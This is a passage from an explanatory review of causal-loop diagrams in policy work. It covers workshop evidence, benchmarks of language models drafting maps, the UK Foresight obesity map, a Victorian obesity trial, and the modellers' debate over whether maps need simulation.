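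Both maps could be right, since each group probably drew what it knew best. But a council that commissioned only the housing association's map would not have seen that more visitors could harm the wildlife they came for. The workshops also differed in format. The housing association met online in three short sessions, while the other group met in person. Pluchinotta and colleagues compared the maps' themes and central variables because they considered counting shared arrows impractical for maps with about 100 variables each.

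*Hygiene system modeling for toileting in schools* reports more agreement. Two groups of experts worked with nine factors, and the same three drove the system in both groups' maps: leadership and partnerships, resources, and staff. These factors are so broad that they could drive almost any public programme.

*Assessing the efficacy of group model building workshops in an applied setting* (Valcourt, Walters and colleagues, 2020) compared maps derived from participant interviews with maps from later workshops. People agreed more about factors, links and feedback when they met as a group. Agreement helps people who have to act together, but one persuasive colleague could also lead a group to agree on a false arrow.

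### The evidence behind each arrow

When drafters disagree about an arrow, a reader needs to know where the arrow came from. Jalali and Beaulieu (2023), in *Strengthening a weak link*, examined 72 articles from 2018 to 2021 that contained causal-loop diagrams. Half came from *System Dynamics Review*, the field's main journal, and half were highly cited articles from other journals. Only 44% stated directly how the authors made the diagram, and only 38% described the method fully.

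Of all the articles, 25% gave a source for every arrow. The share was 44% in *System Dynamics Review* and 6% elsewhere. Another 54% gave sources for some arrows. The rest gave none or relied on workshops or the authors' own assumptions, which Jalali and Beaulieu did not check for sources. They recorded whether authors named their sources but did not check whether those sources supported the arrows, so even the best-documented maps may contain false arrows. They also quote Sterman's warning that a diagram without evidence can do harm by "providing false confidence".

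### Maps drafted by language models

Large language models, the AI programs behind chatbots, can turn a written description into a map in seconds. Schoenberg, Girard and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Can AI Build SD Models?*, tested 11 models on texts that used invented nouns, so that the models could not rely on information from their training. If a text said that fewer plimbs mean fewer dorfs, and that more dorfs mean fewer plimbs, the correct map would have a plus arrow from plimbs to dorfs and a minus arrow back.

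These 24 translation tests ranged from a single arrow to five overlapping loops. A language model passed a test only if it found every arrow and sign and added nothing. GPT-4.5 preview and o1, both from OpenAI, passed all 24, while the weakest model passed one. Of the 123 failures, 60 involved only wrong signs, 17 only invented arrows and 2 only missing arrows. The other 44 combined several kinds of error.

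GPT-4o found every arrow but failed 14 tests by marking plus links as minus when the text described them in terms of decreases, as in "fewer plimbs mean fewer dorfs". Richardson's advice to imagine an increase helps people avoid a similar mistake.

Another 18 tests measured whether the language models followed instructions. They had to explain the American Revolution or road rage with, for example, no more than five variables or at least eight feedback loops. GPT-4.5 preview did best, passing 15. Across all 11 models, 40 of the 66 failures came from drawing too few loops. During development, Schoenberg and colleagues had also noticed that the models tended to produce long causal chains with no feedback. An official who accepted such a draft would still be missing the feedback that Sterman describes as missing from political leaders' own thinking.

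### Cloud and local language models

A hospital or police force may be unable to send confidential documents to an outside company. Leitch (2026), in *Benchmarking System Dynamics AI Assistants*, therefore compared language models that companies run in the cloud with models he ran on a powerful desktop computer. He used 53 tests in the same open-source framework. Apart from capital letters and spacing, an answer had to match the key's variable names, directions and signs exactly, so a sensible synonym could fail. These are the best results for some of the models.

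| Language model | Where it runs | Instructions (of 18) | Text to map (of 24) | Updating a map (of 8) | Total (of 53) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Cloud | 15 | 24 | 7 | 47 |
| GPT-5.1 | Cloud | 13 | 23 | 8 | 44 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Cloud | 16 | 21 | 6 | 43 |
| o4-mini | Cloud | 14 | 23 | 1 | 40 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Local | 16 | 23 | 1 | 41 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Local | 11 | 22 | 4 | 37 |
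| GLM-5 | Local | 10 | 15 | 6 | 32 |

The totals include three tests of causal reasoning, too few to separate one language model from another. The best local models were nearly as good as the best cloud models at translating a text into a map.

Updating a map was harder. The language model had to add the changes described in a passage to an existing map while keeping every old arrow. Local language models often dropped old arrows and invented new ones to close loops that the passage only implied. This could harm a policy group that revises its map over several meetings, because an arrow that members had agreed on might disappear between meetings without anyone having questioned it.

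Extra arrows were also common when the instructions set an upper limit. Local language models added them in 49% of those tests and cloud models in 33%. All the models had more trouble with a text that left out a step between a cause and its effect.

Results in everyday use could be worse than these, because Leitch reports each language model's best score across several settings. But newer, more capable models have since replaced many of the ones tested in both benchmarks, so the failure rates are probably out of date.

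### Faithful to the text or true of the world

Both benchmarks mainly test whether a map is faithful to a text or an instruction, not whether it is true. An arrow between plimbs and dorfs can't be checked against the world, because neither exists. A map of a real document can be faithful and still leave out something important. For example, a perfect translation of a plan without feedback, such as the NHS workforce plan that Jones and Allin criticised, would score well even though it left out the loop from workload to resignations.

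The tests on road rage and the American Revolution concern real events, but they check only whether a map includes the requested variables and how many variables and loops it has. A map with eight false loops about road rage would meet the requirement of at least eight. A user who keeps asking for more feedback loops may therefore get a map that looks more like system dynamics but is less accurate.

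Language models can also draft a map from their general training, without being given a document. Schoenberg and colleagues warn that articles and websites often present correlations as causes, and that the web may be missing the knowledge of some groups, including children, older people and indigenous societies. Asking several language models would not solve these problems, since they have probably learned from many of the same texts. Liu and colleagues note that results vary between products, versions and attempts. Repeating a request can therefore show which arrows need a closer look, such as one that appears in only one draft out of five, but an arrow that appears in all five may still be false.

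A more direct check is to ask which sentence in the document each arrow is based on. A nurse manager could then see whether the document supports the arrow and, separately, whether the document is right about the hospital. Few of the human authors in Jalali and Beaulieu's review made this check possible.

Neither benchmark tests whether these drafts help the people who use them, and Schoenberg and colleagues acknowledge that such tests are still needed. Their software gives the language model the user's current map so that people can build on it step by step instead of receiving a finished one. They also worry that if mapping becomes easier, fewer people will do the thinking themselves. The oil industry students used their finished diagram less and less, which gives some reason for concern.

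## Maps in policy work: case reports and participants' ratings

Group model building, in which a facilitator helps people map their own problem, has spread quickly in public health. *Application of group model building in implementation research* (Estrada-Magbanua, Huang and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 72 studies, more than half of them from 2017 or later. Most were about nutrition, hospital administration or environmental health, but workshops can also address specific laws. *Using qualitative system dynamics modeling to understand overdose bystander behavior* describes six workshops on Connecticut's Good Samaritan laws, which give some legal protection to people who call for help at a drug overdose. Health experts, first responders and residents with personal experience of the problem mapped what influences bystanders.

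Case reports like these describe real officials, budgets and rivalries, which the laboratory experiments lacked. But their authors can rarely say what would have happened without the map.

### From invitation to map

Organisers first invite people who know different parts of the problem, such as officials, community leaders and residents. Most groups have 5 to 12 members and meet for two to four workshops, according to *Group Model Building*, an early version of a review that Rouwette, Vennix and van Mullekom completed in 2002. *Applying system dynamics methods for local obesity prevention*, a report from Amsterdam, explains that facilitators choose from a collection of short exercises, called scripts, and combine them to suit the group.

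*Implementing a stakeholder-driven community diffusion-informed intervention to create healthier, more equitable systems* describes six meetings that a committee in Greenville County, South Carolina, held between October 2019 and July 2020 to discuss what influences obesity among young people there. At the first meeting, members looked at a graph of obesity rates over time, shared their hopes and fears, and sketched graphs of their own. They also made connection circles, writing variables around a circle and drawing arrows between those that affect one another. At the second and third meetings, small groups worked on turning this material into causal-loop diagrams, and the researchers and local organisers refined the work before the fourth.

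Many groups also vote on which variables matter most. Estrada-Magbanua and colleagues describe an exercise called "dots", in which participants stick dots beside the variables they consider most significant and the facilitators rank the variables by the number of dots. The ranking shows what the group cares about, but a variable with many dots may still have a weak effect. Finally, the group uses the map to think of actions. *A protocol of a pilot randomised trial (Action-RESPOND)* describes RESPOND, a project in the Australian state of Victoria in which local teams ran three workshops and then used their diagrams to find measures that suited their own community.

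These mapping projects take much longer than the laboratory tasks. In one that Rouwette and colleagues describe, each participant spent about 12 hours on a map, attending three three-hour sessions and completing three workbooks that took about an hour each.

The workshops don't require much equipment or schooling. In Zambia, facilitators worked with small-scale farmers in places without electricity. They used glasses of water to explain stocks and flows, and pictures of maize and coins to represent variables. When researchers returned a year later, the farmers said these props had helped them see how the system was connected.

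### The Foresight obesity map

In 2007 the UK government's Foresight programme, which studies long-term problems, published a map of obesity that is probably the best-known policy map. Vandenbroeck, Goossens and Clemens explain in *Tackling Obesities* how they drew it in four workshops, attended mainly by academic experts, with further work in between.

At the first workshop, the experts chose energy balance as the variable that the rest of the map should help to explain. Energy balance is the difference between the energy people take in and the energy they use. The mapmakers drew a few loops around it and collected about 150 causal links from scientific reviews. At the second workshop, experts judged the direction, strength and certainty of these links and picked out about 25 as the most important. The next draft listed 55 variables. At the third workshop, the experts approved its basic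 design and proposed 42 more variables, but feared the map might become too complex to be useful for decisions. After a fourth workshop on physiology, the finished map had 108 variables and 304 arrows.

Three kinds of loop form its core:

- In a balancing loop, people who run short of energy feel a need for food, make an effort to get it, and need it less once they have eaten.
- In a reinforcing loop, the habits and institutions that people developed to obtain food in times of scarcity keep them accumulating energy when food is plentiful.
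- In another balancing loop, people consciously restrain themselves when they have had enough.

The other variables surround this core in groups that range from individual psychology to food production. In one of the outer loops, people who want convenience buy prepared food, lose their cooking skills and then want more convenience.

The map has technical weaknesses that matter for policy. Vandenbroeck and colleagues use the popular definition of a plus sign, that two variables rise and fall together. This is misleading here because someone who eats less than last year but still more than they burn will keep gaining weight. The map also leaves out delays, which the mapmakers say any later edition would need to include. They could not establish which core loop dominates, or when.

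The project team used the map to examine policies, starting with 56 ideas and choosing 17. For those that fitted on the map, they traced the effects from the variables each policy would change towards the core. Together the policies touched almost every part of the map, but they missed a group of variables around stress and lack of social contact, and the food industry's business model, which is driven by pressure for growth and profit. This finding is useful even without numbers, because a minister could see at a glance that no policy on the list would change the industry's incentives.

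The team could not tell from the map which policy would work best, so they ranked the 17 policies using a general "ladder" by the systems thinker Donella Meadows, on which changing a system's goals ranks as more effective than changing its physical flows. This put a tax on unhealthy food near the bottom and an attempt to change cultural norms near the top, although the ranking was not based on any estimate of how much weight gain either would prevent. Vandenbroeck and colleagues acknowledge that a proper assessment would need evidence on how strong the links are, and that they had little. They had also hoped to draw separate maps for different classes, ethnic groups and ages, but the data were too sparse.

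### Reception of the obesity map

The map has 304 arrows, and its density drew complaints and earned it the nickname "spaghetti diagram". *We Need to Talk About Complexity in Health Research* describes a workshop where health researchers argued about the map. Some valued it as a way to communicate, while others thought it too abstract and simplistic.

A year after publication, Foresight reported that the map had attracted interest from scientists and policymakers. The fullest assessment is *Dusting off Foresight's obesity report* (Jebb, 2017), by a professor who had contributed to the project. Jebb says England's first obesity strategy was openly based on Foresight's approach and that its 2011 successor also drew on the report. She thinks the map gave people a more balanced picture of how individuals and their surroundings contribute to obesity, though it was "sometimes derided for its complexity".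 The map was meant to stop scientists and policymakers from focusing on single initiatives, but she says they still tended to do so.

Jebb was close to the project, and her account is one person's judgement of how opinion changed. No one seems to have recorded what officials believed before they saw the map. She says it would be foolish to credit the report with the slower rise in obesity since 2007.

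She considers an economic model from the same project "perhaps the most tangible impact". The UK Health Forum refined it, and public health bodies used it to estimate the effects of obesity and the cost-effectiveness of measures against it. The project's numerical projections were less successful. By 2017, estimates of obesity in 2030 were almost ten percentage points lower than Foresight had projected. The map contained no forecast, so ten years of data could not test it in the same way.

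### Official instructions for using a map

*Tackling Obesities* also contains general instructions for mapping, the nearest thing to official guidance in this case, although the report states that its views are not government policy. Under these instructions, mapmakers start with the variable they most want to understand, draw the few loops that drive it, and then repeatedly add variables and check the links. To choose where to intervene, they look for reinforcing loops to break and for "leverage points", which are variables with many arrows going in and out. They then follow each proposed policy along the arrows to look for side effects. Foresight's *Reducing obesity* combines the map with future scenarios so that policymakers can ask whether a measure would still make sense in a different kind of society.

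Following the arrows is sensible advice. The rule about leverage points is riskier, because counting arrows can help managers find where to look but not decide what to do. In the map of the nursing shortage, the most connected variable is workload, with three arrows in and three out, so managers who followed the rule would try to reduce it. Their quickest option would be to book more agency shifts, which may backfire by using up the recruitment budget.

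The count also depends on what scientists have studied. Vandenbroeck and colleagues say that the number of variables in each part of their map partly reflects the available evidence, most obviously when comparing food with physical activity. A variable may therefore look like a leverage point because researchers have studied it a lot.

### Decisions that changed after a workshop

Some workshops have led to specific decisions. Estrada-Magbanua and colleagues describe a project in Fiji (Waqa and colleagues, 2017) in which 18 middle and senior managers from the ministries of health and agriculture attended three sessions to map why officials used so little evidence in food policy. In their diagram, they traced the problem to poor consultation, too little contact with outside groups, and delays caused by political and vested interests.

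Each ministry then chose a part of the map it could influence. The agriculture ministry decided to publish guidelines on consulting its partners, and the health ministry decided to publish messages to counter the food industry's influence on consumers. Both agreed to endorse a government policy on sharing data. Estrada-Magbanua and colleagues attribute this success partly to the participants' seniority, which gave them the authority to act on what they had drawn. These commitments don't show whether Fiji's food policies or diets improved.

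A partnership working with Latino families in public housing in Los Angeles had a grant for a programme on substance use and sexual risk. In 2018 it held a three-hour workshop with parents and young people. In their graphs over time, the young people drew increasing household responsibilities and police presence, while the parents drew declining respect and language differences. Neither group identified substance use or sexual risk as a concern. In response, the organisers replaced the planned programme with bilingual family meditation sessions and designed a second programme on the effects of policing.

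This is stronger evidence than a participant's statement that the workshop was useful, because the original plan shows what the organisers would otherwise have done. It is weaker evidence for causal-loop diagrams in particular, because the decisive information was what worried the families, and the organisers might have learned that from an ordinary meeting. They had also not yet evaluated the new programmes, so it is unclear whether the families' preferences led to a better choice.

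### What the reviews count

A few success stories cannot show how often workshops succeed. Akkermans and Vennix (1997), who assessed six projects, complained that little was known about the method's effectiveness beyond anecdotes and consultants' assurances. Rouwette and colleagues then collected 81 cases and recorded which outcomes were reported for each.

| Outcome | Reported | Reported as absent | Not mentioned |
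|---|---|---|---|
| Greater insight | 67 | 4 | 10 |
| Changes in the organisation | 33 | 3 | 45 |
| Better communication | 31 | 1 | 49 |
| Commitment to the results | 27 | 3 | 51 |
| Changed behaviour | 21 | 1 | 59 |
| Positive reaction | 21 | 0 | 60 |
| A common language | 6 | 2 | 73 |

They also report consensus in 37 cases, although the two subtotals add up to 27. The final version, *Group model building effectiveness* (2002), covers 107 cases.

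The success rates in this table can vary widely depending on which cases are counted. Communication improved in 31 of the 32 cases that report on it, or in 31 of all 81. When a report doesn't mention an outcome, the project may not have produced it, or the authors may not have looked for it or may have found it too obvious to report. For changes in the organisation, Rouwette and colleagues compare the 33 cases with the 64 projects that dealt with real problems, which suggests that about half led to changes. The results are also mostly about simulation models, since only 18 of the 81 projects stopped at a map or another qualitative model.

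The newer reviews are larger or stricter, but the evidence they cover has similar gaps. Scott, Cavana and Cameron (2016), in *Recent evidence on the effectiveness of group model building*, found at least 45 quantitative studies. They concluded that the method helps people communicate and agree, with some evidence that it does so better than traditional facilitation. But nobody had compared it with other methods of structuring a problem, and there was little evidence for choosing one exercise over another. They called for studies of several cases at once, in real settings, with more objective measures. Valcourt and colleagues responded to such calls by comparing workshop maps with earlier interviews.

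All 72 of the health studies in the 2023 review reported new insight, but only 11 reported evaluating their sessions. For many of the others, the claim probably rests on the authors' impressions. Consensus was reported in 43 studies, better communication in 39, an influence on policies or programmes in 23, changes to an organisation or system in 14, and good results from those changes in 9. Estrada-Magbanua and colleagues point out that such changes take time, and that the studies that found them followed their projects for up to five years. The low numbers may therefore understate the effects, but most of the evidence still concerns what happened during the sessions.

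Readers need to check what case reports mean by "implemented". Øvretveit (2022), in *Modelling a System to Help Improve It*, comments on five healthcare projects in which staff helped build models of their own services. Only one, in obstetrics, counted as implemented, which meant that the team used the model, not that patients received different care. "Testing" the model meant asking staff whether they agreed with it.

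### Why success is hard to establish

Participants' ratings are the easiest evidence to collect but also the easiest to doubt, because people who have given up two working days may not want to call the time a waste, and they may tell a friendly facilitator what they think the facilitator hopes to hear. Rouwette and colleagues found no report of a negative reaction in any of their 81 cases, and they cite the modeller Henry Weil's warning that clients and consultants may both play down bad results to save face.

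Only two of those cases measured insight and agreement objectively. Both found a significant gain in insight, but the results for agreement were weaker. In a health insurance project, Verburgh found no significant increase in how closely participants' mental models matched. Huz and colleagues, who had a comparison group, found that participants agreed more about goals but not about strategies. People may therefore leave a workshop thinking they agree more than they do, and discover their differences when they have to choose a policy.

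The lack of comparison groups is a separate problem, because organisations tend to seek help when things are at their worst, so they may improve anyway. If NHS England had held a mapping workshop on nursing in June 2023, its organisers could have claimed credit three years later for halving the vacancy rate, even though the rate would have fallen without it. In *Group Model Building Wins*, Dwyer and Stave (2008) compared two groups working in parallel on a real problem and judged that the method clearly helped. But with only one group of each kind, the difference could have come from the people in the groups rather than the method. McCardle-Keurentjes and colleagues compared 13 groups of each kind and found no overall advantage.

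Failures are also less likely to reach a journal. Suppose 50 of 100 workshops change a decision, and organisers write up 30 of the successes and 5 of the failures. Readers would see a success rate of 86%. Nobody knows the real proportions, but Rouwette and colleagues were troubled by how few negative reports they found. They note that consulting firms may keep projects confidential.

They also give reasons not to dismiss the case reports. Many describe exactly what a client learned, and clients co-wrote 11 of the publications. People are also less likely to be mistaken about whether a budget changed or a production line was reorganised than about whether anyone gained insight. This defence is strongest for cases like the one in Los Angeles, where the earlier plan is on record.

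The published failures often had little to do with reading diagrams. One project, on an issue that was politically sensitive and too broad, produced no insight, commitment, better communication or consensus. In two others, the modelling results implied that the organisation should change how it rewarded its staff, and managers were not eager to do so. A student running an imaginary company can change the pay scheme without offending anyone, but a hospital director who accepts every arrow on a map may still refuse to act on it because a powerful department would lose money.

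A workshop may also be more than a problem needs. Øvretveit compared two efforts to set up large vaccination clinics, one run as a research project jointly with staff and one in which experienced managers solved problems as they arose. The managers were faster and achieved similar results. Neither effort tested causal-loop diagrams, but the comparison illustrates that people usually still work on a problem when there is no workshop. Gerrits and Vaandrager (2017), in *Group Model Building in a Pressure Cooker*, ran a field experiment with a public organisation to see how far group model building could be compressed when time or money is short. They observe that facilitators have to adapt the method so much to each setting that it is hard to accumulate evidence about what works.

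### A trial in ten communities

The best field evidence comes from rural Victoria. *A Community Based Systems Diagram of Obesity Causes* (Allender, Owen and colleagues, 2015) describes how 12 local people mapped the causes of childhood obesity in their community. Researchers, including Allender, then tested a similar approach in a randomised trial called WHO STOPS (the Whole of Systems Trial of Prevention Strategies for Childhood Obesity). In 2015 they assigned five communities to start at once and five to wait. In each of the first five, leaders attended three workshops and built a causal-loop diagram. A local health organisation then helped residents plan and carry out their own measures.

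Le, Gaskin and colleagues (2026) report in *Cost‐Effectiveness of a Cluster Randomised Whole of Systems Trial of Prevention Strategies* that the programme had no effect on children's body mass index (BMI), adjusted for age and sex. Children's quality of life, as rated by their parents, improved compared with the waiting communities. The parents' ratings are open to some of the same doubts as workshop participants' ratings, whereas the children were weighed and measured by trained staff.

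According to *Comprehensive application of a systems approach to obesity prevention*, average BMI scores in the first five communities fell significantly in the first two years and then rose again, while those in the waiting communities stayed the same. An earlier evaluation would therefore have been more favourable. Most case reports follow their projects for much less time than it took this reversal to appear.

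The programme cost the government an average of A$382,905 per community over two years, or A$314 per pupil. About a fifth of this went on the workshops and around 70% on setting up and staffing the local organisations, so drawing the map was a small part of what the trial tested. No community received the same money and staff without a map. The trial also cannot show whether the diagrams were wrong, the measures were too weak, or four years was too short.

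Communities also differed greatly in what they did with their maps. Le and colleagues collected detailed records for two communities. Over two years, residents carried out 86 measures in one and nine in the other. A second group of communities was due to start in 2017, but bushfires, staff turnover and changing priorities delayed it until 2019. The later Action-RESPOND trial therefore addresses a practical need by helping communities carry out their plans.

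## The argument over whether a map needs a simulation

In the Victorian obesity trial, community leaders drew a map and residents then planned their measures. The method that Forrester published in 1961 puts a simulation between those steps, and modellers have argued since the early 1980s about whether they can ever leave it out. Almost all of them accept that you can't tell from a map alone how a system will behave. The map of the training loop, for example, fits both a shortage that closes and one that swings more and more widely. They disagree about how much a map is worth without a forecast, and whether a forecast built on guesses is any better.

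### Maps that stand alone

The British modeller Geoff Coyle did most to start the argument. Coyle (1999) recalls in *Qualitative Modelling in System Dynamics* that the early textbooks, including his own, treated simulation as indispensable. In 1983 he and Eric Wolstenholme proposed that a careful description of a system could be useful in itself. Their example was the nomads of the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara. Coyle and Wolstenholme were so unsure of the numbers there that they doubted a simulation would help.

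In *A Methodology for Qualitative System Dynamics* (1985), Wolstenholme gave four reasons for stopping at a map. Modellers can put numbers on every variable in only a small share of the problems that need analysis. The people who most need to think about systems are seldom comfortable with mathematics. A full study often takes too long, and the simulation may not add enough to justify the work. He proposed that analysts confirm the map with the people in the system, mark the doubtful links and the delays, and work out who controls what. They would then do a "hand simulation" of each loop, pushing each policy to its extremes to judge how the loop is likely to behave.

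Coyle later insisted that nobody in this movement had ever said behaviour could be reliably inferred from a complex diagram. But in the System Dynamics Society's *Models, Maps, and Levels of Evidence*, the modeller Jack Homer recalls that Wolstenholme and others thought it might be possible. Wolstenholme's procedure fits Homer's account better than Coyle's, although Wolstenholme admitted that analysts who don't simulate have no objective way to test their improvements. Taking one loop at a time also misses the hardest part, which is judging which loop is stronger.

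Peter Senge's 1990 bestseller *The Fifth Discipline* brought maps to a much larger audience by presenting the system archetypes to managers. According to Homer, some readers concluded that they could go straight from an archetype to a solution. Richardson, in *Problems for the Future of System Dynamics* (1996), worried that these readers didn't know where the archetypes came from. Most were based on simulation models, and some of the insights dated back to Forrester's *Urban Dynamics* (1969). As Richardson reads the history, people have inferred behaviour from a map only when the map is extremely simple or when they recognise a structure that someone has already checked by simulation.

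He took a warning from cybernetics, which began in the 1940s by drawing and describing circular causes but soon turned to communication and computing. He suggested that researchers gave up on loops partly because they couldn't draw reliable conclusions from the maps. This reading of the field's history is plausible but hard to test. His condition about recognised structures is also harder to meet than it sounds, since the map of the nursing shortage matches two archetypes that suggest different remedies.

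### Coyle's arithmetic

Richardson asked when to map and when to model. Coyle replied that modellers should also ask when their numbers do harm. He had no quarrel with simulating production or cash flow. His target was "soft" variables, such as customer satisfaction or morale, which modellers often have to guess. A typical formula is

new orders = basic orders × satisfaction multiplier

where the multiplier falls below 1 as customers become less satisfied. The modeller has guessed twice, first that satisfaction affects orders and then how the effect varies with the level of satisfaction.

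Many models multiply several such factors. If the multipliers for satisfaction, quality and price are all 0.5, orders fall to 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125 of the basic level. But customers may react only to whatever bothers them most, in which case orders would fall only to 0.5 of the basic level, four times as high. Coyle had seen models with as many as ten multipliers. Ten multipliers of 0.5 would cut orders to less than a thousandth of the basic level, about 500 times too low if only the worst factor matters.

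The factors may also overlap. If customers are dissatisfied because the quality is poor, the formula counts the same complaint twice. And if revenue from orders pays for quality improvements, an error in the number of orders will alter the quality multiplier, which alters orders again. Coyle called what can result "plausible nonsense", a phrase borrowed from an earlier critic, Nuthmann.

### The end of the Maya

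Coyle's main example was a 1977 model by Hosler, Sabloff and Runge of the collapse of the Classic Maya civilisation in Central America in the ninth century. They wanted to simulate a theory from the archaeological literature in which the ruling elite's prestige depended on monuments. When something threatened their prestige, the elite took commoners off the land to build more. Food production fell and more people died, and the elite responded by having even more monuments built, perhaps to placate the gods.

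Coyle admired the model's clear purpose and its use of only about 40 variables, but not its numbers. The modellers assumed that a monument lasted 1,000 years. Many have stood that long, but a temple can lose its religious or political importance centuries before it falls down. The modellers also assumed that the elite adjusted its building towards a target averaged over 75 years, for which Coyle found "not a shred of evidence".

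In the simulation, the population grows for about 300 years, and building surges around 700. By 800 there are about three million Maya, with an average age of 13. Nearly all of them die within ten years. Shortly after 820 the population is about 10⁻³⁶ of a person, with an average age of eight months. But according to the archaeologists Coyle cites, the Maya were still putting up carved stone monuments in 889, there is little evidence that the common people died suddenly, and millions of their descendants live in Guatemala today.

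Coyle concluded that the modellers should have stopped at the diagram, because its loops showed that the theory could explain the collapse. But this conclusion infers behaviour from a map, and the simulation is the best reason to doubt it. Once the theory had numbers, it produced an extinction that never happened. Coyle also remarked that the theory leaves unclear whether the commoners starved or did something else. A map can leave this vague, but anyone writing an equation for the population has to decide.

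The failed simulation doesn't show whether the theory or the guessed numbers were wrong. The modellers could find out by running it again with monuments that matter for 100 years instead of 1,000, or an elite that thinks 20 years ahead instead of 75, but Coyle doesn't describe any such runs. If every reasonable combination wiped out the Maya in a decade, the theory would need changing. If some combinations produced a slow decline, archaeologists would know which numbers to look for.

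### A hospital, a utility and a civil war

His other cases are about problems that people still had to manage. One map, based on conversations with a friend who was a hospital consultant, shows the treatment of elderly patients with fairly mild psychiatric disorders. They live at home under the care of general practitioners (GPs) and occasionally need a short stay in hospital. If the beds are full, they wait. A longer stay keeps patients well for longer afterwards, up to the point where they get used to the institution and may need to return sooner. The map has four links that change sign in this way, and Coyle thought nobody could determine where the turning points were.

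He still drew some practical advice from the map. The hospital doctors knew little about how many people were waiting, partly because there were two waiting lists, the official one and an informal one in the GPs' heads. He proposed a committee that would meet about every three months to review both lists and adjust the length of stay. He also suggested letting the number of occupied beds influence discharges as well as admissions. He thought the map was more valuable for showing consultants, GPs, administrators and patients' families that they were all part of one system, and he wanted the map on the committee's agenda.

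The advice is sensible and needed no equations. But Coyle doesn't report whether the hospital followed it. The committee would also add a feedback loop with its own delay. If the committee reacted too strongly to a long queue every three months, it could overshoot, like the planners who kept adding training places. Coyle says only that discharges would need "a careful balance".

Coyle also mapped the Year 2000 computer problem at a large British utility. The company was repairing its systems while preparing contingency plans in case the repairs failed. The map suggested that unless the company was certain of the repairs, it should make sure it could carry out the plans. Coyle warned against scoring that ability from 0 to 1, because a score of 0.5 could mean that half of the plans would work or that all of them would half work.

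The hardest case was Angola during its civil war. Coyle's map showed the warring parties, their interests, and four ways outsiders might intervene. He thought simulating all this would be "verging on science fiction". In a later paper, he reports that the client called the map "brilliant". This praise is evidence that the map was a good briefing document, a use hardly anyone disputes, but not that it led to better decisions about Angola. Even Coyle thought the full map was becoming too complicated to count as a simplification.

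### The case for simulating anyway

Coyle raised his question in the field's main journal in 2000, and Homer and Oliva replied the next year in *Maps and models in system dynamics* (2001). They argue that simulation nearly always adds value, even when data are uncertain and the variables are soft, because a simulation, unlike a map, can be formally tested. They agree that maps are useful for describing a problem and its possible causes and solutions, but recommend simulating whenever the stakes are significant and there is enough time and money.

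Their most interesting claim is that a simulation helps even when it is too uncertain to support a conclusion, because it can show what information is missing. Coyle's hospital is a good place to try this. Suppose 300 patients alternate between four weeks in hospital and 20 weeks at home. The number of beds they occupy is

beds = patients × weeks in hospital / (weeks in hospital + weeks at home)

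which comes to 300 × 4/24 = 50. The doctors are considering a six-week stay but don't know how much longer it would keep patients at home. If the time at home rises to 36 weeks, the hospital needs 43 beds. If it rises only to 24 weeks, the hospital needs 60. The two policies need the same number of beds when the time at home is 30 weeks. The doctors therefore don't have to know the whole curve, only whether patients who stay six weeks remain at home for more than 30. A dozen discharges wouldn't settle it, but a year's records might.

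This sum leaves out the queue, deaths and new patients, which a full simulation would include. But with it, a ward clerk could help estimate a link that Coyle considered unmeasurable.

A modeller can test the uncertain formula for orders in a similar way. Suppose basic orders are 1,000 a month, the satisfaction and price multipliers are both 0.9, and the quality multiplier is 0.2. The company can afford to raise either the quality or the satisfaction multiplier by 0.1.

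| How the factors combine | Orders now | Orders if quality improves | Orders if satisfaction improves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply them | 162 | 243 | 180 |
| Only the worst counts | 200 | 300 | 200 |
| Take the average | 667 | 700 | 700 |

The formulas give order numbers that differ by a factor of four, so the company shouldn't use any of them to plan production. But improving quality is the better choice under two of them and no worse under the third. A simulation can therefore help someone choose a policy even when its forecasts are useless. If the better policy had depended on the formula, the company would have learned only that it had to find out how customers decide.

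Sterman (2002), in *All models are wrong*, argues for simulation more strongly than Homer and Oliva do. He calls it essential even when the aim is only insight, because people cannot work out the behaviour of complex systems in their heads. He also quotes Forrester's argument that leaving out a soft variable for lack of data amounts to giving it an effect of zero, "probably the only value that is known to be wrong". This is a good argument against dropping morale from a simulation, but it doesn't apply to Coyle, whose maps include morale without giving it a value.

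Sterman's other argument is more damaging to Coyle. He says people can nearly always find a way to measure something once they recognise it matters. For example, a model of the car leasing market led General Motors to start researching how customers choose between a new car and a good used one that has come off a lease. The company had ignored the question because its managers thought of new and used cars as separate markets. But an arrow on a map might have prompted the same research, so the example supports measuring more clearly than it supports simulating.

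He draws maps himself, and says that many executives and policy makers gain a great deal from noticing loops they had missed. But he believes that the best mappers owe their skill to years of simulating. If he is right, Coyle's success with maps is a poor guide to how a beginner would do.

### Bad formulas in good journals and games

Some modellers who want to simulate share Coyle's worry about how their colleagues do it. McLucas, in *Incorporating Soft Variables Into System Dynamics Models*, describes a training simulator for managers with about 60 variables, some 20 of them soft. One of its equations was

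organisational performance = qualifications held by individuals × individual's motivation level

Reviewers for an international system dynamics conference accepted the paper about the simulator, although nobody had established a scale for either factor or a reason to multiply them. Managers who trained on the simulator would see the results of their decisions but not the equation that produced them.

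McLucas proposes a register of tested ways to measure things like stress and motivation. Where no measure exists, a panel of experts would estimate each influence on a scale from 0 to 1 and give it a weight. The weights add to 1, so the combined influence can never exceed 1. This prevents the runaway shrinking Coyle complained of. But McLucas concedes that adding the influences is an assumption that still needs checking, and that small changes in the weights can alter the result. The estimates are still guesses, but his method is an improvement because it makes them consistent and easy to inspect.

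### The price of a simulation

Coyle (2001), in *Rejoinder to Homer and Oliva*, said the two sides largely agreed. He accepted that simulation could add something in many cases, but doubted that it was always worth the money. He thought the risk of being misled probably outweighed any benefit when a problem involves several soft relationships that nobody understands well. He also observed that both positions rested mostly on personal experience and anecdote, and asked for proper research.

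The little evidence he had was ambiguous. In his 1999 address he mentioned data from a leading consultancy, which suggested that simulations generally gave more insight than maps. But the firm stressed that its own consultants, not the clients, had gained the insight. If the consultants had spent months learning what the clients already knew, the simulations had added little for the clients.

Coyle then tried to put a number on value for money in *A Possible Method for Assessing The Relative Values*. In the paper's example, a client is choosing between a map that takes a week, a simulation of about 50 variables that takes a month or more, and a very detailed simulation that occupies several people for months. The client compares four criteria in pairs, saying which matters more and by how much. A standard calculation turns the answers into weights. The analyst rates the three options on each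 criterion in the same way. Each option's final score is the sum of its ratings, each multiplied by the weight of its criterion.

| Criterion | Client's weight | Map | Small simulation | Large simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low cost | 0.232 | 0.751 | 0.178 | 0.071 |
| Easy to understand | 0.402 | 0.480 | 0.406 | 0.114 |
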